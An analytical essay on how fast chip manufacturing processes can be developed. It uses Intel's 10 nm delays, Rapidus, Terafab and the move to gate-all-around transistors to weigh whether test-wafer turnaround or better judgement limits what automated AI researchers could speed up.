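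A shortage of customers could slow learning too, because making many chips of varied designs helps reveal defects. *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the company has signed up 17 partners to help customers design chips. In the same article, an investment director told Reuters that the biggest question was still whose orders would fill the fab.

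### Terafab's plan for one site

Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have proposed saving time outside the fab's main production line. Their Terafab project, announced in March 2026, would make masks, process wafers, and package and test chips in one building. Musk said engineers could then make a chip, test it, revise the mask and repeat without shipping wafers between sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*.

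This would probably save less time than it seems. In an industry survey that Semiconductor Engineering cites, mask makers expected to take 9.5 days to produce and ship a mask for a 10 nm or 7 nm chip. Analysing samples on site instead of at an outside laboratory can save up to 13 days, as in the Chip History Center's example. Even if masks took no time, the two changes together would save about three weeks per cycle, compared with the 70 days that Rapidus hopes to save during the run.

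Terafab has not yet produced anything that could test the idea. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) reports that in May 2026 SpaceX told prospective investors it had agreed only "a general framework" with Tesla. Neither Tesla nor Intel, which had joined the project in April, was obliged to stay. Work on a research facility in Austin, Texas, started in April, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026), and construction of the main factory began in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026).

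Musk is aiming for a working SRAM test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* reports that he put "big error bars" on the dates. The test chip date looks difficult. Unofficial sources expect Terafab's first EUV machine in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026), and Rapidus took about seven months from receiving such a machine to measuring transistors. To meet the target, Terafab may have to get its machine earlier, use another company's, or make the first test chip with older lithography.

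### What faster runs are worth to automated researchers

A difficult process can take many more learning cycles than Chiang's six, as Intel found with 10 nm. Suppose a process takes twelve cycles, each with three months of processing and one month of thinking, and each cycle depends on the last. The programme would take four years, or three if the thinking were instant. If better thinking also halved the number of cycles, the total would fall to eighteen months.

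The table repeats the calculation for other run times, counting 30 days to a month.

| Time per run | 12 cycles, a month's thinking in each | 12 cycles, instant thinking | 6 cycles, instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 60 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| 90 days | 48 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| 50 days | 32 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 15 days | 18 months | 6 months | 3 months |

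Faster runs and faster thinking make each other more valuable. Instant thinking makes the twelve-cycle programme 1.3 times as fast when runs take 90 days, but three times as fast when they take 15. Cutting runs from 90 days to 15 makes the programme 2.7 times as fast with human engineers and six times as fast with instant thinking.

A company with automated researchers would therefore have a much stronger reason than today's manufacturers to keep queues short by leaving equipment idle. Today's three-month waits partly reflect the economics of selling wafers, so they are a poor guide to the shortest possible wait. If Rapidus achieved its 15 days for ordinary research lots, waiting for wafers would limit process development much less than Chiang's cycles suggest. A fab would still need enough machines to run all those lots without queues.

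### How fast the number of experiments could grow

Running more lots and shortening queues both require more equipment. Rapidus took 21 months to go from breaking ground to starting its first lot, with billions of dollars in state support and a process IBM had already developed. Terafab's Austin facility would have to produce a working chip within 14 months of breaking ground to meet its target. Full-scale leading-edge factories in the United States can take three years or more to build.

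Getting the equipment can take as long as constructing the building. A new customer would probably wait a couple of years for one of ASML's EUV machines, according to comments by the analyst Stacy Rasgon reported in *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026). Musk says that ASML and other suppliers have brought forward their deliveries to Terafab. But the supply chain has little spare capacity, so unless the toolmakers increase their output, early delivery to one company delays delivery to another, and the total number of experiments worldwide does not increase.

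An established manufacturer could act sooner by moving machines from production to research. Rapidus eventually plans to make 25,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*. If an established fab of that size gave 10% of its capacity to research, it would produce 2,500 test wafers a month, and in two months would match everything TSMC ran in risk production for 2 nm. It would lose $50 million to $75 million in sales a month, based on the $20,000 to $30,000 per wafer that Futurum Group gives for advanced nodes.

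A large company could afford that, but the fab would also lose chips. At about 40 working AI processors per wafer, as in the earlier yield example, it would make 100,000 fewer processors each month, and those could have run AI researchers. The trade might well be worthwhile, since thinking would be plentiful and experiments scarce. But the fab could only do this up to a point, and some production machines may not suit the new process.

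After that, the supply of experiments can grow only as fast as companies build and equip new lines. If the supply doubled every two years, a ceiling of 3.3 times today's research speed would rise to 6.7 after two years and 13 after four, provided the extra experiments were as useful as the first ones. Forethought expects the lags to shorten for reasons such as AI designing simpler machines or quicker ways to build fabs, but companies would still have to build and test the first of those machines at the old speed.

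### From a new design to chips in use

How soon successful research adds to AI labour depends on what the researchers have changed. Forethought's estimate of a lag of many months seems about right for a new design on an existing process. With ten days for the masks and 120 for the wafers, the first chips would be ready for packaging after a little over four months. The better the new chips are, the less time it takes to make enough of them to add substantially to total computing power. If the chips already in use amount to B months of output, and the new ones are g times as good, total computing power doubles after B/g months of production.

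Tom's Hardware quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that steady rate, the chips in use would amount to about ten months of current output (12 divided by the natural logarithm of 3.3). A chip twice as good would therefore double total computing power after five months of production, or about nine months after tape-out. A chip ten times as good would do so about five months after tape-out, with most of that time spent waiting for the first wafers. Human designers need much longer than that to reach tape-out. Ishimaru estimates that a dedicated chip takes about three years from concept to shipment, and AI could shorten the design part considerably.

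New lithography machines are a serious objection to the idea that the lag would be months. Forethought counts ASML's research as chip technology, but it lists the years needed for new fabs under chip production. A better lithography machine often needs a new fab, or at least a major refit, before it can make any chips. ASML would first have to build and test the machine, and its customers would then have to install it and develop a process around it. Rapidus bought an existing type of machine for a process IBM had already demonstrated, and almost two years after delivery Rapidus had reportedly not made working memory.

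The feedback loop could therefore begin at companies such as Nvidia with design improvements, which need no changes to the factory. Forethought expects companies to favour these at first because they take effect quickly. Improvements to manufacturing processes would come later, and those that depend on new lithography machines would come later still.

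## Intel's 10-nanometre delays

Intel planned to sell processors made on its 10 nm process in 2015, but volume production didn't begin until 2019. The company had plenty of money and thousands of engineers throughout. Automated researchers might have saved years if the delay came from a bad plan, but they could have done little if it came from waiting for test wafers.

### Four years of new dates

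Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, announced the target of making 10 nm chips by 2015 in September 2012, according to CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015* (2012). Intel was still developing its 14 nm process at the time. That process ran late, and in February 2015 Bohr said he expected 10 nm in 2016. De Maesschalck (2015) reports in *Intel confident it can shrink to 7nm in 2018 without EUV* that Bohr was pleased with the 10 nm pilot line and hoped to avoid a repeat of the 14 nm problems.

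Five months later, chief executive Brian Krzanich moved the first product to the second half of 2017. He said he meant "millions of units", not samples (*Q2 FY2015 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2015). He explained that lithography was getting harder as features shrank, and that a new node now took Intel about two and a half years instead of two. In March 2017, the presentation *10 nm technology leadership* (Mistry, 2017) still described manufacturing as on track to start that year.

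Intel said in January 2018 that it was shipping 10 nm processors. These were low-end dual-core chips, restricted to China, with their graphics disabled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Has Banner Quarter, Announces 10nm Systems Available In 2019, Stock Tumbles* (2018). Manufacturers sometimes disable a defective part of a chip so that they can still sell it, so the disabled graphics suggest low yields but do not prove them.

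By then Intel had moved volume production to the second half of 2018. In April 2018, Krzanich moved it again, to 2019, because yields were improving more slowly than he had expected (Intel, *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call*, 2018). In July, Bob Swan, the interim chief executive, promised that computers with 10 nm chips would be in shops for the 2019 holiday season (Intel, *INTC Q2 2018 Earnings Call*, 2018). Intel kept to that schedule. In summer 2019, Intel (2019) reported that its 10 nm Ice Lake processors were shipping, four years after the original target and two years after the one Krzanich set in 2015.

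### The density target

Intel aimed to fit 100.8 million transistors into each square millimetre at 10 nm, 2.7 times the 37.5 million at 14 nm. Mistry's slides give gains of 2.3, 2.1 and 2.5 times for the three nodes before 10 nm. Printing a layer in several passes is expensive, so Intel wanted more transistors from each of those layers. The larger step would also keep density rising at its usual average rate even though new nodes were arriving less often.

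Part of the gain came from ordinary shrinking. The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, and the distance from one gate to the next, the gate pitch, fell from 70 nm to 54 nm. Designers build chips from small standard blocks of transistors called cells, and the height of a cell fell from 399 nm to 272 nm. Together these changes reduced a circuit's area to

(54/70) × (272/399) ≈ 0.53

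of what it had been, which is a density gain of 1.9 times.

The rest of the reduction in area came from two new layout features. At 14 nm, each cell had an unused "dummy" gate at its edge to isolate it from its neighbour. At 10 nm, neighbouring cells shared a single dummy gate, which saved about 20% of the area. Intel saved roughly another 10% by placing contacts directly over the working part of the transistor. With both features, the area falls to about 0.38, close to the 0.37 that Intel announced.

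Krzanich told analysts on Intel's April 2018 call that other manufacturers typically aimed for gains of 1.5 to 2.0 times. He described Intel's target as "maybe 20% more aggressive", but by his own figures it was 35% to 80% higher than theirs. Without the two layout features, Intel's target would have been within the usual range.

### Quadruple patterning without EUV

Intel designed its 10 nm process for immersion lithography, which projects deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. One exposure was enough for wires with a pitch of 84 nm, but the finest wires had a pitch of 36 nm. The fins, thin upright strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current, were 34 nm apart. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018) reports that Intel used self-aligned quadruple patterning for the fins and the two finest wiring layers.

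To make lines 36 nm apart by this method, a fab first prints lines 144 nm apart. It deposits a thin film over them and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. Removing the original lines leaves two strips of film for each one, spaced 72 nm apart on average. Repeating the procedure on those strips halves the spacing to 36 nm.

The final positions depend on the width of the printed lines and the thickness of both films. A small error in any of these makes the gaps between neighbouring lines uneven. The fab also needs more masks to cut the long lines into pieces, and every cut has to hit the right line without touching the one beside it. Krzanich said on Intel's April call that some features took four, five or six layers of patterning, and he blamed the low yields on the defects this patterning caused.

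Intel already knew all of this. In 2012, Bohr said that 10 nm would need quadruple patterning on some layers and that it was "still economical" (Merritt, 2012, *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips*).

### Cobalt wires and contacts over the gate

Intel also replaced copper with cobalt in the two finest wiring layers. Copper atoms drift when a strong current flows through a narrow wire, and the gaps they leave can eventually break it. Copper also needs a barrier to stop it from spreading into the surrounding insulator, and that barrier conducts poorly. However, a large piece of cobalt has almost four times the electrical resistance of a piece of copper the same size.

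As wires shrank, the barrier stayed a few nanometres thick. If a wire is 18 nm wide and has a 3 nm barrier on each side, only 12 nm of copper is left. Cobalt needs only a 1 nm layer, which would leave 16 nm of metal. Electrons in copper travel about 40 nm between collisions, so in such a narrow wire they often hit the walls, which raises the resistance. In cobalt they travel only about 8 to 12 nm, so the narrowness of the wire matters less. Intel claimed that cobalt halved the resistance of the vertical connections in these layers and made the wires 5 to 10 times as resistant to damage from drifting atoms, according to WikiChip Fuse. No manufacturer had used cobalt wiring in volume production before.

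The contacts over the gate required a different kind of precision. Manufacturers usually extend the gate beyond the edge of the transistor and connect it to the wiring there. A contact placed directly above the transistor could cause a short circuit by touching the neighbouring contacts, which carry the transistor's current.

Intel prevented this by covering the gates with silicon nitride and the neighbouring contacts with silicon carbide. An etch can remove one of these materials and leave the other almost untouched, so a slightly misplaced hole still opens only the right contact. According to WikiChip Fuse, this added three manufacturing steps: an etch, a deposition and a polish. These are few among the hundreds of steps in the process, but a fault in any of them could ruin a transistor.

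### Why simultaneous changes slow down learning

A working chip has to survive every source of defects, so the yields of the separate techniques multiply. In the yield formula, defect densities from different sources add up in the exponent. If quadruple patterning, cobalt wiring, contacts over the gate and single dummy gates would each ruin 30% of chips on their own, the combined yield would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. Fixing one technique completely would raise the yield to only 34%.

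Low yield also makes each experiment less informative. Suppose a repair eliminates a fault that affects one chip in ten. It raises the yield from 81% to 90% if the other faults leave 90% of chips working, but only from 9% to 10% if they leave 10% working. The smaller change is much harder to distinguish from chance.

| Yield before and after the repair | Chips needed with and without the repair | Wafers of each kind, for 1 cm² chips |
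|---|---|---|
| 81% to 90% | 120 of each | Less than one |
| 9% to 10% | 6,900 of each | 11 |

These numbers are for a difference of twice its standard error. Engineers can do much better by measuring individual wires and transistors instead of counting working chips. Choosing those measurements is cognitive work, and more of it would have helped. But a test of one structure shows only the faults it was designed to find.

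The causes are also hard to separate because the new techniques depend on one another. If a contact misses its gate, either the contact or the gate could be in the wrong place. Comparing every combination of old and new versions of four techniques would take 16 variants, and engineers could not make all of them with the same masks. A cell designed for contacts over the gate, for example, has no room for them anywhere else. In July 2018, chief engineering officer Murthy Renduchintala told analysts on Intel's call that the challenge was delivering "all the revolutionary modules" that the density target relied on. A module is a group of steps that builds one part of the chip.

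### TSMC's smaller steps

TSMC also first reached about this density without EUV, but in two steps. It began high-volume shipments of 10 nm chips in early 2017 and of 7 nm chips in April 2018. Node names differ between companies, and Electronic Design reports that analysts expected the foundries' 7 nm chips to compete closely with Intel's 10 nm. The table's density gains for TSMC come from area reductions in AnandTech's *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*, except the N7+ figure, which is TSMC's own.

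| Change of node | Volume production | Gain in density |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 16 nm to 10 nm | Early 2017 | At least 2 times |
| TSMC, 10 nm to 7 nm | April 2018 | 1.6 times |
| TSMC, 7 nm to N7+ | Second quarter of 2019 | 1.2 times |
| Intel, 14 nm to 10 nm | 2019 | 2.7 times |

The second of these steps changed little in the factory, though the first was not small. TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2017 that more than 95% of the tools for 7 nm were compatible with those for 10 nm, so it expected yields to rise very quickly. Risk production started on schedule in April 2017. A year later, more than 18 customer products had come out of the fab with good yield and performance, according to TSMC's *Q1 2018 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018).

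TSMC introduced EUV just as cautiously. Its first 7 nm process used deep ultraviolet light (Shilov, 2018). The later N7+ process used EUV for a few layers and kept more than 90% of the existing tools. By October 2019, N7+ yields were similar to those of the original process, according to TSMC (2019).

This approach also gives higher starting yields. Suppose a company introduces two of the four techniques in the earlier example, improves each to a 95% yield, and then adds the other two. The first process would start with a yield of 49% and the second with 44%, compared with 24% if the company introduced all four at once. Engineers would also have fewer new techniques to suspect when something went wrong in the second process.

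Smaller steps did not slow overall progress. TSMC brought its main 16 nm process into volume production in 2015, so its 3.3-fold increase in density took about three years. Intel introduced its 22 nm process in late 2011, and Krzanich said the step to 14 nm took about two and a half years, which puts 14 nm around the middle of 2014. Intel's next increase, of 2.7-fold, therefore took about five years. However, TSMC started from a lower density, and the companies may measure density differently.

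### The case that experiments were the limit

More money would probably not have let Intel launch 10 nm earlier. In the first quarter of 2018, while postponing 10 nm again, Intel paid shareholders $3.3 billion in dividends and buybacks. It already had more than 100,000 employees, and it could have afforded to hire more if that would have solved the problem.

The best evidence for a physical limit comes from Krzanich on the same Intel call. He said Intel understood the yield problems and had defined improvements, but that these would "take time to implement and qualify". Intel announced that Ice Lake was shipping about 15 months later. That was enough time for five runs in sequence if each took three months, though some of it went on ordinary preparation for volume production. An analyst complained in July that 18 months until Christmas 2019 was a very long time to improve yields, but at three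 months each, it is the time needed for the six learning cycles that Chiang considered typical for a whole generation at TSMC.

Swan also said in April that Intel had bought 10 nm equipment it was not yet using. So if experiments were the limit, Intel was probably short of time rather than machines. Engineers could not use the idle tools to test the next change until they had seen the results of the last one. That delay would be the minimum waiting time described at the start.

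The equipment may instead have been idle because Intel did not know which experiments to run. Krzanich was confident that Intel understood the faults, but this is hard to check, and the company had forecast 10 nm products for 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018 and missed every date. If engineers were still looking for causes in 2018, better analysis could have shortened the delay even with the same wafers.

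### The case that better judgement would have avoided the delay

Krzanich said that Intel "bit off a little too much". For its next node, the company lowered the density target from 2.7 times to 2.4 times. Renduchintala said in July that Intel was applying lessons from 10 nm and now balancing density against performance and a predictable schedule. Intel's managers presumably changed their planning because they thought the old plan was part of the problem.

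Intel also had warnings. The 14 nm node was late, and in 2015 Krzanich named the growing number of patterning steps as a reason for longer development. Semiconductor Digest (2017) had predicted that quadruple patterning would be "really ambitious" for the metal wiring, and noted the added complexity and cost when Intel confirmed it. But the same article said the effort might help by making the next node quicker, so it wasn't obvious from outside that Intel had made a mistake.

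Intel would have lost little density by choosing a more modest target. At 2.4 times the density of 14 nm, it would have had 90 million transistors per square millimetre instead of 100.8 million. Leaving out the contacts over the gate would alone have reduced the gain to about that level. TSMC made competitive chips on schedule without EUV, which makes this interpretation more convincing.

To avoid the delay, Intel needed to attempt a smaller increase in transistor density. Its existing engineers could have recommended this, and perhaps some did. More AI researchers would have helped only if they had predicted the delay more reliably and managers had listened to them. The delay was difficult to predict because Intel's previous increase, of about 2.5 times, had been late but had eventually worked, so it was not clear from past results that 2.7 times would be too much.

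TSMC's plan also depended heavily on experiments, and its better judgement lay largely in doing them in a better order. It made 10 nm chips for paying customers before it had to make 7 nm ones, and its engineers learned from those wafers how to run tools that both nodes shared.

### What public evidence leaves open

Intel's statements leave out the information needed to decide between the two readings. On the calls, Intel did not give defect densities, the number and length of test runs, or the dates on which engineers identified particular faults. With those records, an outsider could check the result of each run. Waiting was the main problem if most runs confirmed repairs that the engineers had already worked out. If most runs instead tested repairs that failed, the engineers needed better ideas or simulations.

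It is also unclear which technique caused the most defects. Krzanich blamed multiple patterning, while Renduchintala referred to the new modules in general. If patterning caused nearly all the defects, leaving out the contacts over the gate would have prevented few of them. Intel would instead have needed wider spacing between its finest wires, and would have lost more density than the comparison with a 2.4-fold target suggests.

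The launch date is also an imperfect measure of the technical delay. Intel had improved the performance of its 14 nm products by more than 70% since the first ones, and they were selling at record levels. Renduchintala said the strength of these products was "to some degree" a factor in the timing of 10 nm. With weaker products, Intel might have accepted lower yields and launched sooner.

Both explanations are probably partly right, because an overambitious plan creates more problems, and each problem takes wafers and months to solve. Even if planning explains the whole delay, a better plan would only have kept Intel to two and a half years per node instead of five, so this generation would have arrived twice as fast. That is a large gain for one decision, but far less than the 25-fold acceleration that Davidson's equation gives for a hundredfold increase in thinking. To go much below two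 and a half years, Intel would have needed fewer or faster learning cycles as well as a sensible target.

### The second delay, at 7 nm

Krzanich did not expect similar trouble at 7 nm. That node had a lower density target, and Intel planned to use EUV for it, which would remove many of the patterning steps he blamed for the defects at 10 nm.

In July 2020, Intel announced that yields on its 7 nm process were about a year behind its internal target. It postponed its first 7 nm processors by about six months. Swan, by then the permanent chief executive, said that engineers had found a defect mode that reduced yields and traced it to its cause.

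Intel had identified what it thought was wrong with its approach, changed the plan, and still fell behind at 7 nm, so learning from one planning error may not have been enough. However, 7 nm was also Intel's first node with EUV, so the company was again relying on a major technique it had never used in volume production, whereas TSMC had first tried EUV on a few layers of a process that already worked. Swan's account still suggests that finding the cause of a defect is only part of the work, because engineers then have to run the repair through the fab and confirm that it works without creating another defect.

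## Samsung, Intel and TSMC move to gate-all-around transistors

Intel's delays at 10 nm and 7 nm do not show whether a competitor would have learned faster from the same problem. Gate-all-around transistors allow a better comparison because Samsung, Intel and TSMC all began making them between 2022 and 2025. TSMC started last, more than three years after Samsung, yet by late 2026 it had far more gate-all-around business from outside customers than either rival.

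### How a fab makes the new transistor

In the older design, a transistor's current flows through an upright silicon fin, and the gate covers the fin's top and two sides. Some current leaks through the base of the fin, where the gate has the least control. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This reduces leakage and allows smaller transistors without losing performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*.

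The new manufacturing steps begin with growing alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, each a few nanometres thick. The fab etches this stack into narrow strips and lays a temporary gate across them. Next, it etches the silicon-germanium back slightly at the exposed ends and fills the notches with insulator to separate the gate from the transistor's two terminals. It grows those terminals from the ends of the silicon sheets, then removes the temporary gate. Etching away the rest of the silicon-germanium leaves the sheets suspended between the terminals. Finally, the fab coats every sheet with insulator and metal.

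Several of these steps can fail in places that are hidden from view. The last etch has to remove all the silicon-germanium and leave the silicon almost untouched, and the metal has to enter from the side to fill gaps only about 10 nm high. An engineer looking from above cannot see whether the insulator in a notch is complete. To check these steps, engineers often have to cut up a sample or build enough of the chip to test it electrically, so the new transistor adds work that takes wafers and time.

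Intel also introduced backside power delivery. Most chips carry both power and signals through wiring above the transistors, where the two compete for space. To move the power wires to the back, a fab bonds the front of the wafer to a second wafer, flips the pair, removes nearly all the original silicon and builds the wires there. Bonding and thinning can distort the wafer, which makes the later patterns harder to align.

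### Samsung's early start

Samsung promised in 2021 to begin 3 nm production in the first half of 2022, and it announced on June 30, 2022 that production had started. Samsung (2022) claimed that the new chips used 45% less power and took up 16% less area than its 5 nm chips. The reduction in area is a density gain of only 1.2 times (1/0.84), so Samsung avoided Intel's mistake of attempting a very large shrink at the same time. It started with chips for high-performance, low-power computing and planned to make phone processors later, according to TechPowerUp's *Samsung Begins Chip Production Using 3nm Process Technology With GAA Architecture* (2022).

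Few large orders followed Samsung's move to gate-all-around transistors at 3 nm. Farooqui (2026) writes in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* that the foundry division had lost billions of dollars every year since 2022 because it had too few orders to pay for its factories. The losses include those from older nodes, and Samsung has not given a yield percentage for 3 nm, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the new transistor.

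Samsung's first 2 nm product was its own Exynos 2600 phone processor, which went into some Galaxy S26 phones in early 2026. Some tests found that it used more power than Qualcomm's latest chip for the same tasks, according to UDN's *三星2奈米良率傳逼近60%* (2026). In September 2026, Qualcomm confirmed that TSMC would make both of its new 2 nm processors. 조 (2026) reports in *퀄컴-삼성 '2나노' 수주 막판 불발…수율 높였지만 '가격'서 엇갈렸다* that Qualcomm and Samsung had negotiated until the last moment and that price was probably a major obstacle.

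The shortage of AI chips has since brought Samsung more business. Industry sources cited in *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다* (조, 2026) say customers, including Tesla and Broadcom, have in effect booked all the 2 nm capacity of Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, before it opens. In December, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reported that Amazon and Google were also considering Samsung.

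### Intel's two changes at once

In its 2021 roadmap, Intel planned to introduce gate-all-around transistors and backside power in 2024 on a node called 20A, followed by 18A in early 2025. In September 2024, Intel cancelled its plans to sell chips made on 20A and concentrated on 18A. It started volume production of its Panther Lake laptop processors on 18A in the second half of 2025.

Intel released gate-all-around transistors and backside power to customers together, but it had first tried backside power on test chips with the older fin transistors. When a fault appeared on those chips, the engineers could rule out the new transistor as the cause.

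Intel chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said in November 2026 that 18A yield had been "horrible" when he took over in March 2025 and had since reached 70%. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* notes that he did not specify the kind of yield. He probably meant functional yield, the share of chips that pass basic tests. Some of those chips may still be too slow or use too much power for the most profitable products.

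Nearly all of Intel's manufacturing is still for Intel. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers provided $293 million of the foundry division's $5.8 billion in revenue, or 5%, according to *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (Tan and Zinsner, 2026). Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A in November. Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* reports that the deal is for 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. Intel has not named the customer. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) says it may be Microsoft, which would make the announcement less new than it sounded.

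### TSMC's more cautious step

TSMC began volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025, as planned, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025). The company left backside power for a later node, A16. In *TSMC's N2 Production Launch* (2026), the analyst G. Dan Hutcheson calls N2 a "risk-management node" that changes only the transistor, and gives 65% odds that it will turn out to be a stepping stone to A16. N2 also has new capacitors in its power supply, a much smaller change.

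TSMC was more ambitious about production volume. It usually starts a node with small phone chips, but TechSpot's *TSMC 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* reports that N2 also started with larger chips for AI and other heavy computing. In TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), a TSMC executive said that five 2 nm fabs would begin raising output during 2026 and that yields were improving faster than they had at 3 nm.

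By the third quarter of 2026, N2 made up 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, up from 3% a quarter earlier, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC's total revenue was $46.7 billion, so N2 brought in up to $3.7 billion. Samsung's foundry business, including older nodes, brought in about $3.3 billion in the second quarter, according to a TrendForce estimate quoted by 이 in *삼성전자 테일러팹 9월 가동 어렵다…파운드리 반등도 늦춰지나*.

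### What the yield figures are worth

Only Intel has had a named executive give a percentage for yield. TSMC's chief executive said in October 2025 that N2 had "good yield" but gave no number. The two September estimates for Samsung disagree, and neither comes from the company.

| Process | Date | Yield | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 2 nm | Second half of 2025 | 20–29% | KB Securities, a broker |
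| Samsung 2 nm | September 2026 | Nearly 60% | Unnamed industry sources |
| Samsung 2 nm | September 2026 | Over 70% | KB Securities |
| Intel 18A | November 2026 | 70% | Intel's chief executive |
| TSMC N2 | October 2025 | "Good" | TSMC's chief executive |

Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake, because nobody gave the chip sizes. With the yield formula for clustered defects (c = 2), a 70% yield on a 1 cm² chip implies 0.39 defects per cm². The same defect density gives a yield of 60% on a 1.5 cm² chip and 15% on an 8 cm² AI processor. Samsung at 60% and Intel at 70% could therefore have the same defect density.

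The trend at Samsung is more informative, if the earlier and later yields are for similar chips. For a 1 cm² chip, a rise in yield from 25% to 60% means that defect density fell from 2.0 to 0.58 per cm², and a rise to 70% means a fall to 0.39. Either way, Samsung removed most of its defects in about a year. *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) still described yield as an obstacle that August.

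### Which explanation fits the record

Research spending explains little of the difference. Intel spent more than twice as much on research as TSMC in 2024, although its total includes the design of its own processors. Samsung's parent company could afford four years of foundry losses, so a lack of money probably did not cause its poor start.

Limiting the number of simultaneous changes may have helped TSMC, but it was not enough to bring Samsung customers. TSMC made one big change and met its schedule, while Intel made two, cancelled a node and had bad yields as late as March 2025. Samsung also changed little besides the transistor in 2022, and shrank its chips only slightly.

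Accumulated know-how is harder to judge because nobody can measure it directly. Samsung had made gate-all-around transistors for more than three years when TSMC's N2 went into production, so years of experience do not guarantee a lead. However, Samsung probably processed few gate-all-around wafers in that time. TSMC ran large numbers of wafers on other nodes, and much of what it learned about cleanliness, wiring and lithography would have applied to N2.

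Intel provides some evidence that know-how carries over to a similar node. Tan said in July that Intel's next node, 14A, had a lower defect density than 18A at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes the chief financial officer as saying Intel had not seen such performance since 22 nm. Intel has a reason to present these results favourably because it is trying to win customers for 14A. The results are still what one would expect if engineers had learned from 18A how to make the new transistor and the backside wiring.

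The later part of each ramp fits well with the idea that yields improve with production volume, because more volume gives a company more wafers to learn from. It doesn't seem to matter who buys the chips. TSMC has the most outside customers and says its yields are improving unusually fast. Intel has almost no outside customers, but its own processors fill the fab. In the second quarter of 2026, its 18A output rose by more than 50% and yields stayed ahead of expectations. Samsung's estimated yields rose in the year it began making a 2 nm chip for its own phones.

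But high yields also cause high volume. Samsung once made Qualcomm's top phone processor on its 4 nm process. People in the industry complained about the process's yield and power use, and Qualcomm gave most of its later flagship chips to TSMC. TSMC then learned from making those wafers too. Better yields also directly raise the output of working chips, so Intel's rising output does not prove that higher volume came before better yields.

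Volume cannot be the whole explanation, because TSMC's 2 nm memory test chip had already passed 50% yield about two and a half years before volume production. That early result must have come from test wafers, analysis and experience with older nodes. Most plausibly, this know-how gave TSMC a good starting point, and customers' wafers then helped it improve faster.

Samsung's Taylor factory may soon provide a better test of whether volume causes learning. Industry estimates put its eventual capacity at about 50,000 wafers a month, and customers have reportedly booked it largely because TSMC has no spare capacity. Samsung would then gain volume for reasons largely unrelated to its yields. If volume does cause learning, Samsung's defect density should fall noticeably faster once the factory is busy.

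### Who pays for learning from production

Early production is expensive. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, which the company blamed mainly on the early expansion of N2. On revenue of $46.7 billion, that is about $600 million. Some of this is the cost of new machines rather than low yield. But customers help pay for this learning by buying the wafers.

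The gap in volume between companies may grow. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* mentions estimates of up to 140,000 wafers a month for TSMC's N2 and about 40,000 for Intel's main 18A fab. These are rough capacity figures, and actual output is probably lower.

A simple learning curve gives a rough estimate of how such a gap affects yield. If defect density falls by 15% whenever the cumulative number of wafers doubles, a leader that has processed eight times as many wafers as its rival (three doublings) has 0.85³, or 61%, of the rival's defect density. If the rival's yield on a 1 cm² chip is 60%, the leader's is 72%.

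Better analysis could close part of this gap. In Lam's etching contest, combining an algorithm with the best engineer made each trial two to three times as useful. The table assumes that AI could do the same for production wafers at the rival company.

| What the rival has | Yield on a 1 cm² chip | Yield on an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| Its own wafers and today's analysis | 60% | 9% |
| Twice as much learning from each wafer | 64% | 11% |
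| Three times as much learning from each wafer | 67% | 13% |
| Eight times as many wafers | 72% | 17% |

So AI would close between a third and just over half of the yield gap on the small chip. The true effect could be larger, because engineers can study only a little of the sensor data that fabs collect. But the leader could use the same AI on eight times as much data, in which case the rival would improve but not catch up.

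### What AI systems could take from existing records

A surprising amount of know-how seems to fit into documents and data. According to Borecraft, TSMC can start up five fabs in a year partly because it runs them with identical recipes, equipment and yield-management procedures. Engineers at the fifth fab don't have to rediscover what engineers at the first one learned. An AI system with access to the same records could also start with that knowledge and search for patterns people had missed. It would also retain information about failed experiments that the engineers who ran them had forgotten or never written up.

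The same recipe can give different results on different machines, which is why TSMC keeps the equipment identical. Rapidus started from IBM's 2 nm process but has reportedly struggled to make working memory in its own fab. Automated researchers at a new factory would probably begin with a much better first guess than Rapidus had, but they would still need to run wafers to find out how their machines differed.

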